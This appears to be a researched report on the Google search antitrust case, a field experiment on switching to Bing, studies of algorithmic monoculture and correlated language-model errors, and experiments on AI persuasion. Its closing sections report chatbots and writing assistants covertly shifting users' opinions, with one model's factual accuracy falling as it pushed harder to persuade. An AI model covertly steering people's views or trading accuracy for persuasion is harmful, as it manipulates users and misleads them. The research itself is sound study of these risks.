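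The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. According to figures MacKenzie cites from the judgment, Google handled 89.2 per cent of general searches in the United States and 94.9 per cent of those on mobile devices.

The court relied on both Google's high market share and barriers to entry to find monopoly power, because share alone was not enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*. The barriers included high capital costs, Google's brand and its control of the main ways to reach users. Google wanted the court to count sites such as Expedia and Yelp as competitors, which would have made its share smaller. The court refused because those sites answer only some kinds of queries.

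Google paid other companies to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022, and its devices account for more than half of American searches. *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, also lists contract terms that stopped Apple from diverting queries elsewhere and stopped Android phones from coming with rival search services.

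The court found that Google's default deals closed off much of the market, gave rivals less reason to invest, and denied them the scale to improve. Scale matters because each search provides evidence of how good the results are. If someone clicks on a link and comes straight back, the page probably wasn't what they wanted. The deals brought Google more of this data, which it could use to improve its results and attract more searches. The advertising income from the extra searches also helped pay for the next deals.

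Search stayed free for users, so advertisers bore the direct cost. The court found that Google had profitably raised prices for text ads "substantially above the competitive level", according to a passage quoted in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

Critics of the ruling think people use Google simply because it is better. One critic points out in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* that Google has 80 per cent of searches on Windows computers, where Microsoft's Bing is the default.

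### How generative AI changed the remedies

In September 2025, the same court decided what to do about the monopoly. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) states that generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the original trial had described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made them central to the argument. Much of that hearing was about how to stop Google's dominance from spreading to AI.

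The court therefore applied its ban on exclusive deals to the Gemini app as well as to Google's search engine, browser and older voice assistant. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini to get the Play Store, Android's app store. It may not make payments for search depend on the placement of Gemini, or forbid partners from offering a rival's AI. It also may not make revenue sharing conditional on a partner keeping any of these products for more than a year.

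Google may still pay for default placement. The government had asked the court to ban these payments, but the court thought a ban would cause substantial and sometimes crippling harm to the companies that receive them. The court also refused to make Google sell the Chrome browser or show users a menu of search engines.

Under a six-year court order, Google must share part of its search index and some data on how users interact with results, but no advertising data. It must supply this at its marginal cost, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*. It must also let competitors use its search results and text ads while they build their own systems.

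A language model has little information about events after its training, so many chatbots send a query to a search engine and give the results to the model before it answers. The industry calls this grounding. OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership, but Google declined. OpenAI had quality problems with other suppliers and began building its own search index. Google sells grounding through its cloud service, but customers do not receive the ranked results, and Gemini can use some search features that outsiders cannot. Google's position in search can therefore help it in AI even where it has no default placement. According to the consultancy FGS Global's *Antitrust Alert Judge's Remedies Decision in Google Search*, the court widened the group of companies entitled to Google's data to include AI developers.

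The opinion also includes OpenAI's early estimate that it had about 85 per cent of the American market in December 2024, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 3 per cent for Claude. OpenAI's estimated share was close to Google's share of search, yet the court called the AI market "highly competitive". New companies kept entering, funding was plentiful and the best models kept overtaking one another. In search, by contrast, the court had found that no new rival had entered and no existing one had taken share from Google.

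Neither side accepted the outcome. In July 2026 the government asked an appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision to let Google keep sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* similarly criticises the remedies for leaving the conduct at the centre of the case largely untouched. Vaheesan thinks companies as rich as Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without the payments, though this argument is weaker when applied to Mozilla, which is far smaller.

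Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding. It argued in October that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

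### Paying people to try Bing

The court had to infer from documents and testimony what users would do if Google were not the default. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* by changing the default for some users. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final analysis covers 1,461 of them, about 96 per cent of whom normally used Google.

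The researchers assigned the Google users to groups at random. One group only had to choose a default search engine, and received help setting it. A second group could earn money by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a search engine. A third could earn $10 by making Bing the default for two days, after which nobody reminded its members to change it back.

| Google users | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share later |
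|---|---|---|
| Control group | No payment | About 1% |
| Asked to choose a default | No payment | 2.5% after two months |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked to choose | 60% | 22% after two months |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days | 73% | 40% after four weeks |

Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference, so they were not staying with Google to avoid the effort of changing a setting. Trying Bing had a large effect, and a third of the people who switched to it for $10 kept it when they had to choose again. When the researchers asked people who had kept Bing why, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it.

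Inattention also mattered. In the group that changed its default for two days, 42 per cent of those who still had Bing at the end said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 per cent said they wanted to keep it.

Many Google users were nearly indifferent between the two search engines, since an offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31 per cent. But even when the offer was $25, Google kept about a quarter of the searches.

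Bing users behaved differently. When the researchers asked them to choose a search engine, Google's share of their searches rose from about 4 to 18 per cent, and a paid trial of Google had no further effect because they already knew what Google was like. The rise partly supports the critics of the ruling, since some people used Bing only because it was the default. But Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google has 98.7 per cent of searches among desktop users of its Chrome browser and only 22.4 per cent among users of Microsoft's Edge. Google's high share on Windows therefore depends partly on how many people install Chrome, which they may do for reasons unrelated to search.

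The researchers used the results to build a model of demand. Bing's share among Chrome users is

$$\text{share} = (1-\varphi) \times S(q-c)$$

where φ is the fraction of people who never think about changing their search engine, q is how good Bing seems compared with Google, and c is the cost of switching. S is the fraction of attentive users who would choose Bing. The estimated switching cost is less than a cent, but φ is 34 per cent. If Chrome users knew Bing's true quality, 18 per cent would prefer it. Only 66 per cent of them ever consider the choice, so Bing would get about 12 per cent. Its actual share is 1.3 per cent because most Chrome users think Bing is worse than it is.

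Allcott and colleagues then calculated how different policies would affect the whole American desktop market.

| Change | Google's share | Benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Bing becomes the default in every browser | 50.1% | –$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |
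| Everyone is attentive and well informed, and can switch at no cost | 75.8% | $5.92 |

Google would keep three-quarters of the market even if rivals faced no obstacles. Around 13 percentage points of its share come from habit and mistaken beliefs about Bing. Making Bing the permanent default would cut Google's share the most, but would leave many people with a search engine they like less. MacKenzie reports that when Mozilla changed the default in its Firefox browser, many users switched back to Google, often immediately.

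The court's data-sharing order resembles one of the least effective policies in the table. The one-year limit on default deals could matter more, because it lets rivals bid regularly for default placement, where people would try them.

The experiment excluded phones, where Google's share is highest and switching may be harder. The participants were also paid survey-takers, who may respond more to small sums than most people. The model covers only the short run, so it leaves out the possibility that a larger Bing would invest more and improve.

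### How much search data improves results

Allcott and colleagues estimated the value of data by following 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measuring how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. Because interest in a topic can fade for reasons unrelated to the quality of the results, they counted only improvements that came from a change in which page Bing ranked first.

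More data raised the click rate, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of the number of searches for a term added roughly half a percentage point. If Bing had all of Google's data, its average click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

Two earlier studies cited in the paper found effects of a similar size. A 2017 study by He and colleagues found that the click rate rose by about 2 points as searches for a term increased from 300 to 1,900, compared with 1.5 points in the new estimates. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 in the new estimates.

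Users also seem to respond weakly to the quality of results. For some participants, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the links on each page of Bing's results. These participants rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The margin of error includes both no effect and a fall of about 9 points.

These findings measure what extra clicks would add to a search engine that Microsoft has spent years improving, so they do not show that the court was wrong about scale. A newcomer with almost no data would gain more. Rare queries also matter, since more than a third of Bing's searches are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year. But the findings suggest that a company already close to the leader in quality needs the leader's data less than it needs users to try its product.

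### How AI assistants compare with search

Default settings contributed less to ChatGPT's rise than to Google's dominance. ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, and Apple only began building it into its devices that December. Most of the companies that control defaults are now trying to catch up with OpenAI. Google installs its Gemini assistant on some Android phones, where it opens when the owner holds down the power button. If defaults work for AI as they did in the Bing experiment, they will first help Google, Microsoft and Meta take users from ChatGPT. They could later protect whichever of these companies comes out ahead.

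People also seem more willing to try several AI assistants than several search engines. Only 6.6 per cent of participants in the search experiment made more than a tenth of their searches outside their default engine, whereas the OECD found that users of smaller chatbots almost always use a large one too. Chatbots also write code and make images, so a person may prefer one for work and another for pictures. Using several chatbots weakens the main thing that protected Google, which was users' ignorance of the alternatives. That ignorance may still protect ChatGPT, because many of its users may never have tried another chatbot.

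The data loop is less direct for AI. A click on a search result helps rank that result for the next person, whereas a conversation about someone's tax return does little to improve the model's answers on other subjects. Korinek and Vipra considered user data a modest source of improvement for foundation models. But grounding brings some of the search loop into AI, because a chatbot that looks things up depends on the quality of the search index it uses.

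Opening a different chatbot is as easy as changing a search engine, which MacKenzie says takes perhaps twenty seconds. Stored memory makes leaving harder, because a rival would have to learn about the user's family, work and unfinished projects again. A dollar was enough to get many people to try Bing, but someone who values their assistant's memory at $50 will not switch to a slightly better rival, even if they have tried it and know it is better.

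Answering one more search query costs very little, and advertising pays for it. AI answers cost more. At GPT-4o's late-2024 price, a 500-token answer cost half a cent, but an agent that generated two million tokens during a long task would have cost $20. Companies therefore charge for heavy use, and people who would use two free search engines may not want to pay for two AI subscriptions. But an AI company can also win customers by charging less than its rivals. Bing could not undercut Google, which is free, so Microsoft gives Bing users rewards worth up to $10 a month.

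Advertising also gave Google the money to defend its position. Search ads brought in nearly $200 billion in 2024, according to MacKenzie, and Google spends about $26 billion a year on default placement. That placement spending would be almost two-thirds of OpenAI's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. An AI company without a large advertising business could not easily buy defaults on that scale. The court still allows Google to pay for Gemini's placement.

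A chatbot gives one answer where a search engine traditionally gave ten links. In the Bing experiment, reversing the results cut clicks on the top link from about 24 to 8 per cent of searches, but the share of searches that led to any click fell only from 36 to 30 per cent, because many people found a better link further down the page. Someone who gets a single bad answer has no list to scan, though many chatbots link to their sources.

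Search engines are also starting to give single answers. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the links. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that people who used them searched more and were more satisfied. There was also some evidence that they clicked on fewer ordinary links. Because the summaries appear in its search results, Google can move its search users to AI without persuading them to open a new app. None of the older search engines had this advantage when Google challenged them.

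### Personal agents as the next gateway

The comparison with search may become closer as assistants start to act for people. At the remedies hearing, an OpenAI executive described plans for a "super assistant" that could, for example, find a pair of shoes and buy them. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all released personal agents for consumers by November 2026, and argues that these agents could become the main way people shop, read news and deal with public services. The article introduces the Open Markets Institute's longer report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*.

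A company that controlled the AI agents most people shop through could charge shops a commission on every sale, or have its agents favour businesses that pay. It could also use what it knows about a customer to help sellers charge that person more. Google has already been able to overcharge advertisers because they had no other way to reach most people who search. Shops could face the same problem with agents and might find it harder to notice, because an agent can pass over a shop without showing anyone a ranking.

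Colville expects the existing technology giants to have the advantage because they can connect agents to their other products. According to the article, 29 Google products are tied to Gemini's personal assistant, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Android, and 18 Microsoft products are tied to Copilot. An agent that can already read someone's email and calendar is more useful than one that has to ask for access.

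The count covers the routes these companies have to users, but users may not take them. Microsoft put Bing into Windows and still lost most Windows users to Google. Colville also accepts that the risks are lower if people can easily change agents. How easily they can do so depends on whether they can take their agent's memory with them and whether companies such as Google give rival agents access to users' email and calendars. Search offers little evidence on either point because people who switched from Google to Bing could still use Gmail.

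## Models and tests of many institutions relying on the same AI

Being able to change AI agents easily protects people from a supplier that overcharges, but not from a mistake that every agent makes. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers, such as banks assessing loans, rely on the same algorithm or model. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of near-identical plants.

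*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make independent mistakes.

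The smallest case has three candidates. Suppose one is a star and the other two are worth practically nothing to a firm. In one of the paper's versions, the probability of a ranking is

$$\Pr[\pi] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\phi^{-d}$$

where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As an illustration, let φ be 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm.

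| Who ranks | Star comes first | Star comes second | Star comes third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| The algorithm | 60.2% | 27.4% | 12.4% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list. They miss the star only when the algorithm ranks the star last, so they hire the star 87.6 per cent of the time. If both use recruiters, the firm that chooses first gets the star 57.1 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter makes a fresh assessment and picks the star 73 per cent of the time. Together they hire the star 88.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with the algorithm, even though the algorithm is better than a single recruiter.

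The firms will still choose the algorithm, as each one's chance of getting the star shows.

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.8 per cent chance instead of 44.2 per cent.

The result depends on the recruiters making independent mistakes. If they all made the same mistakes, they would hire the star only 85.7 per cent of the time, and the algorithm would be an improvement. The result also depends on the algorithm being only slightly more accurate than the recruiters. If it ranked the star first more than about 62 per cent of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it.

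Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, with this type of error, however good the recruiters are, some algorithm is more accurate than they are but makes the firms worse off. Other types of error can give different results. For example, sharing a ranking makes no difference if each place on the list comes from a fresh draw among the remaining candidates.

The losses also look modest. In one of the paper's examples, the hires are worth about 4 per cent less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results can improve drastically if firms consider what their rivals will do instead of simply following the algorithm's recommendations.

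### When the same person fails everywhere

A small loss for employers can hide a large one for a few applicants. *Picking on the Same Person* introduced a measure of this, called outcome homogenization. It compares how often a person fails at every institution with how often that would happen if the failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{a person fails at every institution})}{\text{FAIL}_1 \times \text{FAIL}_2 \times \cdots \times \text{FAIL}_k}$$

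Here FAIL is the share of people who fail at each of the k institutions. Suppose three employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions were independent, 12.5 per cent of people would be rejected by all three. If 25 per cent are actually rejected by all three, H is 2. If the employers all use one model with the same criteria, all three reject the same 50 per cent, and H is 4.

A high value does not prove that anyone made a mistake. For example, every law firm should reject a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam.

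In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Outcomes were more alike when the researchers trained only a simple final step on top of an unchanged foundation model than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Two companies that build on the same model may therefore make different decisions.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the first large-scale evidence from real employers. The researchers studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the hiring-assessment company pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, a model compared applicants' play with that of people already doing the work. On average, the models recommended against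 41.8 per cent of applications.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none of them. If each application had an independent 41.8 per cent chance of failure, the figure would be about 3 per cent. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at several employers. Some employers also used the same model.

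For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters designed the applicants to be similarly appealing, whereas real applicants differ more and some would do badly with any assessor.

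Applying more widely lowers the risk of being rejected everywhere. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring that risk below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Whether rival models make different mistakes

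The pymetrics models all came from one company. Employers might get more variety by buying language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three sets of data: 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and 20 models' ratings of how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs.

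In the set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In the set of 349, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. When both were wrong, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

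Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the set of 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5.

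Shared mistakes also make it harder for one company's model to check another's. A model that grades a rival's work will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants.

| How the 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants whom no firm interviews |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% |
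| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
| All with the same language model | 75% |

Using different models helped a great deal, but it still left many more people without an interview than independent choices would have. Some of those people were probably poor candidates, since good assessors should agree about them.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked at where the agreement comes from. They asked ten open models from ten companies to choose which of two invented applicants to interview, repeating this for pairs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training raised the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent.

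Much of the new agreement probably reflects better judgement, because the trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications. But the training also made the models 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older applicants, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten models. An older applicant rejected by one model because of their age would therefore be less likely to get a fair assessment from another.

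These were small models, and the ones Kim and colleagues tested were from about 2024. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Based on the similarity between pairs of models, the expected share was only about 2 per cent.

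Joint error rates for pairs of models can be misleading because they do not determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. When every model is wrong, a customer gains nothing by having them vote or by sending each question to the most suitable one. Chen's result rests on only 17 problems, however, so a few errors in the answer key could change it considerably.

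A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If n equally accurate estimates have errors with a correlation of r, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they made rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty estimates provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could raise that figure only to 1.7. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family, so choosing models by brand would not have helped.

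Some leading models do make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. Claude and Gemini performed best, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.12, while the errors of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. A customer who wants a second opinion therefore has to test which models err differently on the task at hand.

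### How much agreement is too much

All these studies compare observed agreement between models with an assumption about how much independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of assumption can determine the result. Two of the three researchers had helped write the earlier papers on hiring algorithms and correlated errors.

Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly. If they were independent and every question were equally hard, they would both be right or both be wrong 58 per cent of the time. Now suppose half the questions are easy, with a 95 per cent chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 45 per cent chance. The models still average 70 per cent, but their results now match 70.5 per cent of the time because the same questions are hard for both, even though neither model has influenced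 the other.

When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the two multiple-choice datasets that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared. For some pairs of models, it became slightly negative.

That does not settle the matter, because the researchers had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost independent. As they added other companies' models, OpenAI's models began to look similar again. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement between models.

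The researchers could not decide whether the smaller, less varied set of models was a monoculture. In the larger set, models fell into two groups, which corresponded more closely to who had made the models than to which subjects the models were good at. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

The right comparison depends on the question. Someone whom every bank rejects is no better off if the reason is that their case is hard to judge. But the reason matters to a regulator deciding whether to encourage more suppliers, because adding suppliers would not help those people if their cases were also hard for new models to judge.

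### Whether shared errors reach human forecasters

Shared errors would matter more if people adopted them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise".

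Part of that correlation arises because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two people who independently answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The figure therefore does not show how much the models' shared training contributed to the correlation.

Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to test whether people had picked up the models' errors. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After accounting for the movement towards the truth, the crowd had moved about 2 per cent of the distance to the models' answers, with a margin of error from minus 3 to plus 7 per cent.

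The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also used the first crowd forecast after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and none of the three tested models existed. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the models. The result is therefore weak evidence about less experienced people who rely on AI today.

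### Whether sameness shuts more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the most common objection to monoculture, that it excludes more people from opportunities. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether employers use one algorithm or 90. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next.

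They also question whether monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group. One algorithm could rank everyone in a group last, and 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share such an extreme bias. But even someone whom every algorithm ranks second will be jobless if each firm has a different favourite. Which system is worse for a group therefore depends on the algorithms' biases.

A second simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, supports part of this argument. When all firms used the same model, they were less likely to hire the best applicants than when they used other arrangements of language models. But the people they hired got jobs they liked more, because a favoured applicant received many offers and could choose. Sending many applications also helped less. Applicants who sent 30 were about twice as likely to find a job as those who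 sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

The argument is strongest where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every film award used the same ranking, one actor could win them all. A fraud check on new bank accounts is similar, since any number of people can fail it. If every bank used the same check, more people might be unable to open an account anywhere.

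Monoculture could also keep the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Real systems may respond more slowly, since the pymetrics models scored people on the same game results for most of a year.

### What a single algorithm fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that monoculture wastes information. Several independent assessments contain more information than one, so firms with different algorithms can together find better candidates. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms chose better people than one ordinary shared algorithm, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate assessments did best.

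Such an algorithm may be hard to build, because someone would have to collect what every firm knows. It would also gain little from combining models that mostly make the same mistakes. The simulations assumed that the separate algorithms' errors were independent, but the tests of language models give good reason to doubt this.

A shared algorithm can also stop learning too soon. Suppose the first few recruiters on a hiring website ignore a good candidate. The website may then rate the candidate as low quality and stop showing them to anyone, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Five websites with separate records would give the candidate five chances to make a good start.

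Hedden and Raghavan model people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. They prove that, over a long enough period, a society with one shared record is more likely than a society with several separate records to misjudge which option is better. The risk is smaller if some people ignore the recommendations or if the platform deliberately tries uncertain options, as Google and Netflix do.

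### Training models to fail differently

One company could also reduce shared failures by training several different models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when models trained on the same data can avoid all failing the same person. Training involves some randomness, such as the model's starting values. If one model misjudges a person because of an unlucky run, another trained on the same data may get them right. For a certain class of training methods, the chance that every model fails the person falls exponentially with the number of runs.

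Training more models on the same data does not help an applicant if the data include nobody like them. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. A random set of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of including no such applicant, in which case every model trained on it may reject everyone with that background. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. A rival supplier's model would have the same gap if it were trained on the same 1,000 records.

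## Experiments on how one widely used assistant affects opinions, language and ideas

A shared algorithm can lead many employers to reject the same applicant, and a shared assistant can also change what its own users think and how they write. Most experiments on these effects measure opinions right after someone has used a slanted tool for a task the researchers chose. The best evidence on everyday use comes from a field experiment that ended in autumn 2026, which found a much smaller effect than those experiments did.

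### Search rankings and votes

This research began with search engines. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of search results could change votes. They built a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 web pages about two candidates in a past Australian election. Pages favouring Julia Gillard came first for one group, pages favouring Tony Abbott came first for another, and the two kinds alternated for a control group.

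In the largest version, 2,100 Americans who knew little about either candidate said, before and after searching, how they would vote. In the two groups with biased results, the number who backed the favoured candidate rose from 701 to 961 out of 1,400, which Epstein and Robertson reported as an increase of 37.1 per cent.

Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that this measure adds together shifts towards opposite candidates, while a real search engine would favour only one. As a share of all 1,400 people, the shift was about 19 points. The larger figure is a reasonable guide to the winning margin between two candidates, because each voter who changes sides moves the margin by two votes. But Epstein and Robertson were wrong to describe it in their conclusion as the share of undecided voters who change their minds.

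They also tested 2,150 people in India during the 2014 election campaign, all of whom knew the three candidates. The reported increase was 10.6 per cent, which Zweig calculates amounts to between 2 and 4 per cent of the participants, depending on the candidate. Search results seem to matter much less to people who already know the candidates.

Few people noticed the bias, and noticing it did not seem to protect them. In the large American experiment, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate, the increase was 45 per cent among people who noticed and 36 per cent among those who did not. Only 120 people noticed, so the difference could be due to chance.

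Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a congressional committee that the company had examined Epstein's findings and judged the method flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, later found similar shifts on topics such as fracking. All 1,137 participants had said they had no strong beliefs about the topic, so the results apply mainly to undecided people.

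### Writing assistants with a slant

A writing assistant can affect what people express as well as what they read. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions either favorable or unfavorable to social media.

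People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the others to argue for its side. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But their opinions also moved. In a survey soon after the task, 45 per cent of those with the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. The survey does not show how long the change in opinion lasted.

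Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), and attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the shift.

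*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen even to careful people. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they considered. Someone with mixed feelings about social media might accept five sound points in its favour and never think of the points against it.

### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can also answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's agreement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

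The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point to the persuasive effect.

A dominant company would not necessarily have the most persuasive model. Training with ten times more computing power raised persuasiveness by only about 1.6 points. A small open-weight model became at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when the researchers had another model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Smaller organisations can therefore build persuasive chatbots too, but they lack a dominant company's audience.

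Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8 and the canvassers by 7. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

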